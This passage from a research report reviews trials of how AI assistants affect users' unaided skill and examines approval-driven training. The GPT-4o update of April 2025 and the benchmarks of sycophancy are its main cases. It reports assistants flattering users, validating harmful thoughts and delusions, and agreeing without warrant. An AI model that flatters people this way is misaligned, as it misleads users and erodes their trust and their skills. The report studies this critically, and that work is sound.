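The analogy is weakest in the outcomes the studies measured. Cheng and colleagues recorded beliefs, intentions, ratings and a single message written minutes later. A person who becomes surer that she was right may be just as able to see the other side as before. The closest thing to evidence about ability is a study by Bo and colleagues, in which a sycophantic assistant could hinder people from correcting their misconceptions during a technical task. The harm there came from leaving errors uncorrected, which a correct finished answer does not do.

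*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used a task closer to ordinary skilled work. In the study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, received feedback from an assistant at least twice, and then submitted a final version. The assistant was not allowed to write or rewrite the email, so everyone received a form of skill-building help, and only its honesty varied. An automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails between people who had a frank assistant and those who had a flattering one. That result concerns work done with help. But everyone drafted the second email alone after receiving feedback on the first, so comparing those drafts would give a small test of whether frank feedback teaches more.

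### Users who dislike flattery, and models that avoid it

Some users dislike sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's behaviour. In about 9.5% of them, users voiced serious concern about sycophancy, for example that it validated harmful thoughts, and in 1.3% they reported that they no longer knew which replies to believe. Others defended it, and some compared it to a therapist's technique. People who post about ChatGPT's behaviour are not typical users, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common the dislike is.

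Naveed and Fain have better evidence on how ratings respond to flattery. They compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no instructions, and the others were told to put accuracy first, to be mildly flattering or to be extremely flattering. Some participants did the email task, and 200 others used the four versions to discuss topics such as a four-day working week. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no instructions 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%.

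Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and they rated the two flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed small differences, but the pattern suggests that removing an assistant's existing flattery lowers approval, while adding more raises it little. Training on ratings would then keep flattery at its existing level instead of steadily increasing it.

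Some developers have evidently accepted that loss or found a way to avoid it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, the newest from early 2026, on 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. The share of sycophantic replies ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, with several Claude models close to zero. Presumably all 14 were trained on preference data in some form, so such training doesn't necessarily make an assistant sycophantic. The comparison doesn't show what the developers of the more resistant models did differently, and it used invented users, so the rates are not those of everyday conversations.

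The rates also depend on what counts as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a newer benchmark, points out that ELEPHANT's measure of validation flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even when the rest of the reply is correct and independent. A developer who optimised for that measure could end up with a cold assistant instead of an honest one. Counting finished answers has the same problem, because an assistant could score well by withholding solutions from people who have good reason to want them.

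Sycophancy also varied within models. On average, models gave unwarranted agreement to 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. Placing a short profile of the user directly before her message raised the rate in all 14 models, by 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile could instead help protect a user's skills. If it recorded that she had an exam in June, the assistant would have information missing from the message "answer?", and a developer could test whether it offered her a hint.

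## Trials with people: later skill and what their ratings miss

A hint would serve the student with the June exam better than a solution only if claim 3 holds for her. Researchers have tested that claim by giving people an assistant for a task, then taking it away and measuring how they do alone. These trials can show whether unaided performance falls. To show that ratings miss the fall, researchers must also record what people thought of the help, or of their own learning, before they learned their results, and few trials do so.

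### Fraction problems after the assistant goes

The most detailed evidence comes from the three experiments behind the "answer?" example, for which Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group could consult GPT-5, which already had each solution. Everyone then did the same last three problems without the assistant. Pay did not depend on the score, and anyone could skip a problem.

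The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and added three easy problems before anyone could use the assistant. The third gave 201 people eight reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college entrance test. One group could use the assistant on five of the questions, and nobody could use it on the other three.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
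|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably overstates the effect, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They analysed only people who passed an attention check and solved at least three of the first 12 problems. Someone who could not add fractions could still qualify by copying from the assistant, so the control group lost 43 of 163 people and the assisted group only 6 of 191. People who missed the threshold had solved at most two of the 12 problems. If everyone excluded had stayed and solved one test problem in six, the top of that range, the gap would have been about 3 percentage points instead of 17.

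The second experiment removed this bias by using the easy problems to select people. It also gave the control group a panel of worked examples that disappeared when the assistant did. About 12% of each group dropped out of the analysis, and the gap narrowed to 6 points, or roughly a fifth of a problem per person. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was 7 points. The difference in skipping shrank to 3 points, which could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems.

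Giving up explains only part of the assisted groups' lower scores. Among the problems people attempted, the assisted group solved about 71% in the first experiment, compared with 83% for the control group. The figures were about 79% and 83% in the second experiment, and 83% and 90% in the reading test.

Fifteen minutes with an assistant cannot erase what people learned at school. Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations for their results. Working alone may feel slower and harder after an assistant has finished tasks in seconds, and people who have not struggled with a problem do not find out what they can do. Participants received flat pay, which gave them little reason to persist, so the results may reflect willingness as much as ability.

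Two details of the design could also have widened the gap. In the second experiment, the instructions advised the control group, but not the assisted group, to use pen and paper and take their time. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared during the practice stage, so people who had worked it out themselves ten minutes earlier had an advantage over people who had asked for the answer. That advantage is an effect of practice, but it may come from remembering one problem rather than from being better at fractions.

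The experiments by Liu and colleagues support the part of claim 3 about lower unaided performance. But Liu and colleagues report neither ratings of the assistant nor how much people felt they had learned, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have given the assistant a thumbs-up despite the lower performance.

### Answers, hints and who asks for them

The control group in these experiments practised without help, but testing claim 3 also requires comparing finished answers with hints. The second experiment allows this comparison, though participants given the assistant chose how to use it and reported their main use at the end.

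| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped | Change in solve rate since the easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 (61%) | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 (27%) | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not used | 37 (12%) | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who sought hints did about as well as people who had practised alone, and people who sought answers did clearly worse. But the 37 people in the third row got no help, just like the control group, and still scored 12 points higher, which shows how much the sorting matters. They were presumably more able or more determined than average, so the people who did use the assistant were presumably less so. The groups had scored alike on the three easy problems, but so few easy problems measure determination poorly.

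Random assignment allows a rough estimate of how much of the 12-point gap between people who sought answers and the control group was caused by the assistant. If asking for hints and ignoring the assistant both had no effect on scores, the 6-point loss across the whole group comes to about 10 points for each person who sought answers, which is most of the gap. Liu and colleagues did not test whether hints are harmless, because they did not assign anyone to receive them.

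Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar spread among programmers learning something new. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once, and gave them 35 minutes to build two features with it. One randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they knew about in advance. The assisted group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

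Anthropic, which published the study, describes six patterns of assistant use that the researchers identified from screen recordings. Four people who left all the coding to the assistant scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about that code scored 86%. The groups are so small that the figures are only suggestive, and Anthropic does not claim that the patterns caused the scores.

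Still, the last pattern complicates the argument about approval, because the two people who scored 86% behaved almost exactly like the four who scored 39% until the code worked. Both groups accepted a finished answer. A record of accepted code, such as the one Cursor trains on, would look the same for both, even though only one group went on to learn from the answer. The pattern also suggests that a finished answer need not prevent learning if the user goes on to question it. Anthropic's account of the trial gives no figure for how much participants thought they had learned.

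Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came closer to assigning reliance at random, by varying the penalty for getting help. In each puzzle, their 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, two of the three groups could ask for the correct position of one randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request lost one group 0.1 points and the other 0.18. The group with the smaller penalty asked about twice as often, 6.7 times against 3.3.

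After the help ended, all three groups placed objects equally accurately, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 seconds for those with expensive help and 92 seconds for those with none. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute had risen by 1.32 in the cheap-help group and 1.95 in the group without help, though that difference passes only a lenient statistical test. Participants who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for this effort, the number of requests made no difference.

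The trial that most directly compares kinds of help took place in Turkish high schools. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand students one of three ways to practise mathematics: an ordinary chat with GPT-4, a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions, or their usual materials without AI. Grades during practice rose by 48% with ordinary chat and 127% with hints. On an exam without AI, students who had used ordinary chat scored 17% below the group that had practised without AI, while students who had used the hint version did about as well as that group.

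The researchers assigned the kind of help, so this trial is stronger evidence than the sorted groups above. The assistant that gave answers led to a loss of skill, while the one that gave hints led to neither a loss nor a gain compared with ordinary practice. Teachers had supplied the hint version with correct solutions, so it made fewer mistakes, and part of its advantage over the other assistant may come from accuracy.

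### An assistant that waits for the request

A more recent trial, reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. In it, 704 people in the United Kingdom practised on ten fraction problems and then attempted six alone. Some practised with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only when explicitly asked. They solved 62% of the final problems, compared with 65% for people who practised without AI.

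The trial was too small to rule out the 6-point loss that Liu and colleagues found, since its margin of error runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5. If both trials measured the same effect, an average weighted by their precision would put it at a loss of about 5 points.

The two experiments may not have measured the same effect. Only 39% of people with the basic assistant ever asked for a complete answer, and on average they did so on 18% of the problems. In the earlier experiment, 61% said they had mainly sought answers. Maier and colleagues had also told participants that a test without AI would follow, so anyone who cared about the result had a reason to practise. During development, the underlying model tended to volunteer full solutions, and the researchers revised its instructions until it stopped. Giving full solutions only on request might protect people who type a vague request,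 while still letting anyone who wants the answer get it.

The trial also tested two ways to make people rely less on answers. After each problem, some participants saw a short note that described how they had used the assistant, how this had affected their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding, without telling them what to do. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole solution. Another group received both the notes and the points.

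The notes cut requests for complete answers by about 5 percentage points and raised scores on the final problems by about 5. People who had just asked for an answer asked again on the next problem 56% of the time with the notes and 70% without them. The effect on scores is uncertain because the researchers tested only for improvement, and the result would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test.

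Fewer requests for answers cannot easily explain a gain of that size. People with the basic assistant asked for answers on 18% of problems and finished 2.6 points behind the control group. At that rate, cutting requests by 5 percentage points should recover less than one point. The notes may also have made people think harder about the problems they did themselves, or the result may be partly luck. Even with the notes, people scored about the same as those who had practised without AI (67% against 65%).

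The points scheme reduced overall use of the assistant, including requests for guidance, but did not clearly reduce requests for answers or improve scores. Participants who had only the points scheme solved 58% of the final problems, the lowest share of the five groups. A developer who penalised all use might therefore discourage helpful use as well as harmful use.

### What learners believe they have learned

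How well ratings protect a learner depends on f, the fraction of the effect on her skill that she notices. In the Turkish trial, f seems to have been close to zero. Maier and colleagues report that students who had practised with ordinary chat did not recognise that they had done worse on the exam.

Maier and colleagues collected a similar measure. After practice and before the final test, they asked people to predict how many of the six problems they would solve. On average, all groups underestimated their scores, by 0.93 of a problem for people without AI and 0.53 for people with the basic assistant. Subtracting these gaps from the actual scores shows that the assistant group expected to solve slightly more problems than the group without AI (about 3.2 versus 3.0) but solved slightly fewer (3.7 versus 3.9). The differences between groups in how far people misjudged their scores could be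 due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that help inflates confidence.

Such confidence probably comes from success during practice. People with the assistant had solved 77% of the practice problems, compared with 68% for people without it. Wu and colleagues measured how misleading such success can be by predicting each person's later speed from their speed in the middle stage. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. An outside observer or a company with only the results achieved with help would therefore have overrated the skill of the people who had asked for it.

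None of these trials asked people to rate the assistant. Predicting a test score takes more thought than pressing thumbs-up and, unlike a rating button, directs attention to learning. If people misjudge their skill when a researcher asks about it directly, their ordinary ratings are unlikely to be a better guide to it.

### Ratings of human teachers

Universities have collected ratings of teachers for decades and can compare them with what students do later. This is hard when students pick their own professors, since keen students may choose demanding ones. Scott Carrell and James West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Students in all sections of a core course follow the same syllabus and take the same exams, and must then take more advanced courses that build on it.

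Professors who raised their students' results in the course they taught received better evaluations, but their students later did worse in the advanced courses. Professors with less experience and lower academic rank tended to produce better immediate results and worse later ones than their senior colleagues. One plausible reason is that teaching closely to the exam helps students pass it but leaves them with less understanding to build on.

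Claims 2 and 3 predict this pattern, and it arose without any AI. The students gave their evaluations after a whole course, which lasted months, but still before the loss became visible. They were also enrolled to learn, so it is hard to dismiss their ratings as those of people who only wanted a task done. However, the study does not isolate the effect of the kind of help. Professors differ in many ways, and students may have been rewarding good grades.

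In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues varied the kind of help students received. They randomly assigned introductory physics students at Harvard to two versions of the same class. In one, a skilled lecturer explained how to solve a set of problems. In the other, students first tried the same problems in small groups and then heard the explanation. The groups swapped for a second class on a different topic. After each class, students rated it and then took a test.

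The students who had worked on the problems themselves scored higher, but those who had listened to the lecture enjoyed it more, felt that they had learned more and thought the instructor more effective. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that a smooth lecture makes the material seem easy, that beginners are poor judges of what they know, and that students unused to group work take the effort as a sign that the class is going badly. This study is the closest here to a direct test of claim 2 on people who want to learn, with the lecture standing in for a finished answer and the group work for help that builds skill.

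A short test at the end of the same class was enough to reveal the loss, as three fraction problems were for Liu and colleagues. Contrary to Claim 3, the loss in these cases was already there when people gave their ratings, but they could not feel it. A developer may therefore not have to wait months for the missing information. An assistant could collect some of it the same day by occasionally offering a similar problem to solve alone, at least to people willing to try.

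Deslauriers and colleagues also found that students' attitudes improved when an instructor explained early in the course why effortful classes work and why they may feel less productive. The notes in the fraction trial had a similar aim and changed how people used the assistant, but people did not become more accurate at predicting their own scores. People's choices may therefore be easier to change than their sense of what they know.

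### Where ratings and learning agree

The strongest evidence against a general conflict between approval and learning comes from a randomised trial with 211 undergraduates. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave them up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in half the labs could use any AI tool and received a ChatGPT account, while those in the other half could use only traditional resources. They all then took a test without AI, and about a week later they returned to take another test and write another essay, again without AI.

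On the first test, which was unaided, students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points above the other group's average of 56.3%. They were still 5.1 points ahead a week later, a longer period than most of the other trials covered. The essays they wrote unaided in the second session were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

Students' opinions moved in the same direction. Those with access to AI reported 13% more enjoyment, and 88% of users called it helpful. Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed their test scores. Students who had used it gave an estimate close to the measured effect, and the groups that had gained most also thought they had gained most. Students without access overestimated the benefit. In this trial, f looks much closer to one than it did in Turkey.

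The task probably explains much of the difference. Students practise fractions by working through problems, and they lose that practice if an assistant does the problems for them. Learning what carbon capture is takes reading and understanding, and students mostly used ChatGPT to explain concepts, which is closer to getting a lesson than a finished answer. They spent 12% less time writing than the other group and 10% more time reading and searching.

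Within the AI group, results again differed by how students used ChatGPT. About half used it as a tutor, and their gains on the first test lasted. About a third had it do the work, for instance by drafting the essay. Their essays were better while they had AI, but that advantage vanished when they wrote alone. As in the fraction experiments, the students chose how to use AI, so differences between them may explain some of the gap in results.

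The first test had five multiple-choice questions, so the 6.7-point gain is a third of a question. Students with AI broke the rules on that test more often, though Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for at most a modest share of the gain. Stronger students tended to gain more than weaker ones. The enjoyment ratings compare AI with no AI, but claim 2 compares two kinds of AI help. A developer would need to know whether students who had ChatGPT draft their essays liked it more than those who had it explain the subject.

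An earlier trial at Harvard suggests that a tutor designed to teach can improve both learning and students' experience. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the trial had fewer than 200 introductory physics students, who learned more than twice as much in less time with an AI tutor in their rooms as in their usual class, and reported a better experience with the tutor. The trial compared the tutor with a class, not with a chatbot that hands over solutions, so it shows that people can like help that builds skill, but not whether they would like it more than being given the answer.

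*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) describes Vantage, a tool in which students work with AI teammates that the designers deliberately made only partly helpful. Of the 51 users who completed a survey, 69% found the automated feedback helpful and about 70% said they had spent time weighing evidence and arguments. Only 55% called their teammates "good", and a quarter did not enjoy the tool at all, which the researchers attributed partly to its friction. A company that tuned Vantage on enjoyment would have a reason to make the teammates do more of the work, even though most users valued the feedback. The survey did not compare Vantage with a more obliging version, so it does not show how much the friction reduced enjoyment.

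### How long the effects last

Nearly all of these AI trials tested people within an hour or so of the help. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the loss would last for hours or days, or whether daily use would make it grow or fade. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz directly after the coding task, and Maier and colleagues tested people straight after practice.

A short trial may overstate or understate the loss of skill. It may overstate the loss if part of it is a brief reluctance to work alone after getting help, which a night's sleep or a few more problems might fix. The gains Contractor and Reyes measured shrank by about a quarter in a week, and a loss could shrink too. A short trial may understate the loss if small amounts of missed practice add up over a year of homework, or if practice without help mainly improves what people remember weeks later.

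Longer studies of skill loss are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates showed lasting deficits after coursework with AI. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which experienced endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths without AI after months of working with it. The endoscopy study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could have contributed, and it concerns a system that marks suspicious tissue, not a chatbot that users rate. By contrast, Stanford SCALE, which catalogues research on AI in education, summarises a study of an undergraduate statistics course in which students guided in using AI outscored unguided students on unassisted quizzes. The gap was largest on the final quiz, at 16 points. That study did not assign students at random either, so the guided students may have differed from the start.

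The second fraction experiment allows a rough estimate of the loss per task. Compared with practising alone, seeking answers led to an estimated 10-point loss over 11 practice problems, or about 0.9 points per problem. The twenty-week example assumed a difference of 2 points per task between answers and hints. If the difference were 0.9 points instead, and the loss lasted, a learner would have to face more than twice as many unaided tasks before hints became the better choice.

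## Deployed products: what companies measured and what followed

The losses in these trials matter more widely if companies train and select their everyday assistants in ways that favour finished answers. Companies publish little about how they train or select them. OpenAI published more than usual in the spring of 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. This is the best-documented public case of approval signals changing a product that hundreds of millions of people use, but it concerned flattery and bears on skill only indirectly.

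### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem. ChatGPT was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

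In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

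Changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.6 below a frank one on the primary signal and 0.8 above it on thumbs ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the company adds thumbs ratings with a weight of 0.5, the frank reply still scores 0.2 higher overall. If the company instead halves the weight of the primary signal and leaves the ratings out, the frank reply scores 0.3 higher. If it does both, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher.

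OpenAI called its assessment early. It did not identify the primary signal or publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs reward. The case therefore supports claim 4 for flattery but does not show how much of the change came from ratings. Some may have come from other sources, such as the memory feature, which OpenAI found had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

The decision to release the update is better documented. OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before any user sees a model, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, although its researchers were already studying related problems. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and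 later called that the wrong decision.

### The version called HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes the part that engagement metrics played in a ChatGPT update. Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

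The finding about daily return comes from four employees whom the newspaper does not name, and OpenAI's own account does not give the return figures for this update. The reports of the internal dispute also come from unnamed staff. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH off, and three employees described a Slack channel the team created to discuss its sycophancy. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, and that some colleagues questioned why this mattered.

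OpenAI used thumbs ratings to train the update and return rates to choose between versions it had already trained. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the investigation, goes further than this evidence supports when it describes OpenAI as having optimised the chatbot specifically to boost interaction. The outcome matches the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, whose participants were more inclined to return to an assistant that affirmed them.

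Choosing between versions shapes a model less than training does, because the company can pick only from the few it has made, but the effects can add up. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Suppose that each time it chose, from five candidates, the version users came back to most, and that the return rate had a correlation of 0.3 with the tendency to give finished answers. Each choice would move the model about 0.35 standard deviations towards finished answers, and five choices would move it about 1.7, provided each new batch of candidates varied as much as the last. The correlation is invented, and OpenAI weighs other results too, so the real drift could be far smaller or absent.

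After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG anyway because it did not want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman was ready to accommodate them, and customers could choose a "friendly" personality. That month, according to four unnamed employees, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all staff, writing that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising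 daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A company can meet a target for daily users by attracting new users, so the target does not show that it wants people to be dependent. The events of these months show that users' approval can make a correction hard to keep. OpenAI reduced a behaviour it considered harmful, users objected, and within about two months the company had restored part of it as an option. A developer who trained an assistant to hold back answers could expect similar objections and would have a weaker case for ignoring them, because nobody would be in visible distress.

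### Why the same checks would miss lost skill

None of these accounts reports whether HH gave more finished answers than the version it replaced. The tone team's complaint that it was too eager to keep the conversation going could even suggest that it gave fewer. The case can still show how a company's checks would probably handle an update that did shift an assistant from hints to answers. The right-hand column is a prediction.

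| Check | The April 2025 update | An update that gives more finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics and coding | Generally good | Good, because the tests score the model's own answers |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers thought the behaviour slightly off | Little to notice in a correct, complete solution |
| Ratings in the A/B test | Users liked it | Users like it, if claim 2 holds |
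| Daily return in the A/B test | Higher, according to unnamed employees | Higher among people who want tasks done |
| Reaction after release | Complaints at once | Few complaints that anyone could trace to the update |

The last row matters most, because public reaction was the check that worked in April. Users posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd ideas, such as telling one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. The fault in that reply was obvious, but a user who got a correct solution to a fraction problem from ChatGPT would have nothing to complain about. If she later struggled in an exam, she would have no reason to connect this with a particular version of the model.

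The rewards also do less to prevent skill loss than they did to prevent flattery. The primary signal that OpenAI weakened had favoured frank replies. None of the rewards the company lists obviously favours a hint over a complete solution, which can be correct, helpful, safe and well liked at once. The written specification might favour a hint in some conversations. Otherwise, the assistant could shift towards finished answers without any accident in training.

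OpenAI planned to correct for short-term feedback by giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which it did not define. If that means asking people months later whether ChatGPT has helped them, it is a form of hindsight feedback and could detect some loss of skill. If it means counting who still uses the product, skill loss could be mistaken for satisfaction, because people who have lost a skill need the assistant more.

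The company also added sycophancy tests to its release approval process and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. A developer can therefore resist approval signals once it has recognised a harm and can test for it. No similar public embarrassment has forced a company to write a test for skill loss.

### A month with ChatGPT

Most evidence on heavy use of deployed assistants concerns how people feel and how much they see others. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study, came from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to conversations about personal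 topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

The study used questionnaires to measure four main outcomes: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. Emotional dependence meant distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, which is what this report means by emotional reliance. None of the four outcomes measured skill.

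People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers had assigned the kind of chatbot but not the time spent, so lonely people may have talked to it longer. They also had no group without a chatbot, so they could not measure the average effect of a month of use. Most participants used the chatbot lightly. The average across all participants was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

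People with the engaging voice used the assistant for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text. Yet at a given amount of use, they were less emotionally dependent than people with text, though this advantage faded with longer daily use. A company that tried to limit emotional reliance by discouraging whatever lengthened sessions could have dropped the better design.

Even with a skill test, the study would have been very unlikely to detect skill loss. A typical impersonal prompt asked the participant to discuss how historical events had shaped modern technology, and five minutes a day of such conversation takes very little time away from practicing any skill.

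The researchers drew at least one practical idea from the study, to suggest breaks to people in very long sessions. Three unnamed employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not pursue the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. ChatGPT now encourages breaks in long sessions, but this does not help a student who has it do her homework in ninety seconds.

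### Two weeks without an assistant

A trial published in November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI assistants away from people who already used them, which is closer to the comparison that claim 3 needs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI assistant web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Among those who finished, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

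Of these users, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also reported more social support and met more people in person. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% against 14%), which could have distorted the comparison, but reweighting the data to account for this gave similar results. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day.

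Zhao and colleagues did not test what participants could do unaided. Their closest measure was a questionnaire on psychological needs, which includes how competent a person feels. At the end of the two weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in how competent they felt. At the follow-up, people who had gone without AI for two weeks felt more competent, by 0.18 standard deviations, and this difference remained significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

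Regained skill is one possible explanation, but the timing fits it poorly, because gains from practice should have been clearest at the end of the two weeks, not after people had gone back to AI. The 14-day group may have kept practising more, since they reported using AI less at the follow-up. The usage records that some of them shared did not confirm this, because the difference between the groups was well within chance. They may also have been pleased to have finished a hard task. In the fraction trials and the physics classes, people's sense of their own ability was a poor guide to their results, so a feeling of competence cannot replace a test.

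The trial also found no significant difference between the groups in time spent working. People who relied on ChatGPT for work every day did not report working longer hours without it. The researchers recorded hours and kinds of work but not output, so it is unclear whether these people managed without ChatGPT or got less done in the same hours.

Two features of the trial would complicate even a proper skill test. First, everyone in it had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who could no longer do their jobs without AI would probably have refused, so the most dependent users were the least likely to take part. Second, in 7.7% of the comments about how their social lives had changed, participants described asking friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A colleague can also supply a finished answer, so giving up AI does not always mean practising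 the skill.

Still, this is the most promising design available for studying established users. If the researchers had given everyone a short writing or spreadsheet task to do without AI at the start and end, they could have measured whether two weeks of practice restored any skill. With the 500 people who completed the final survey, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

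### Addiction, attachment and delegation

A review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University, concluded that the studies do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan (2026) describes the review, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. News reports often treat heavy use as addiction, which would make the argument about dependence look stronger than it is.

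The conclusion depends on strict definitions. In attachment theory, a person is attached to someone if they stay close to them, turn to them in distress, use them as a base from which to explore, and suffer when separated. Use counts as problematic only if a person loses control over it, lets it crowd out other parts of life, or carries on despite real harm. Someone who likes a chatbot and talks to it every evening meets neither definition. The review also has weaknesses. The reviewers lost the detailed records of their first search and had to check their sources again, and they do not claim that the 12 studies are a complete set. The review found that researchers have not demonstrated addiction, which leaves open whether some users are addicted.

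The 2025 paper *People are not becoming “AIholic”* also warned against treating intensive or habitual use as a disorder. It counted at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Such questionnaires can classify a diligent office worker as an addict. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, considers how compulsive use might develop in vulnerable people but does not present it as an established diagnosis.

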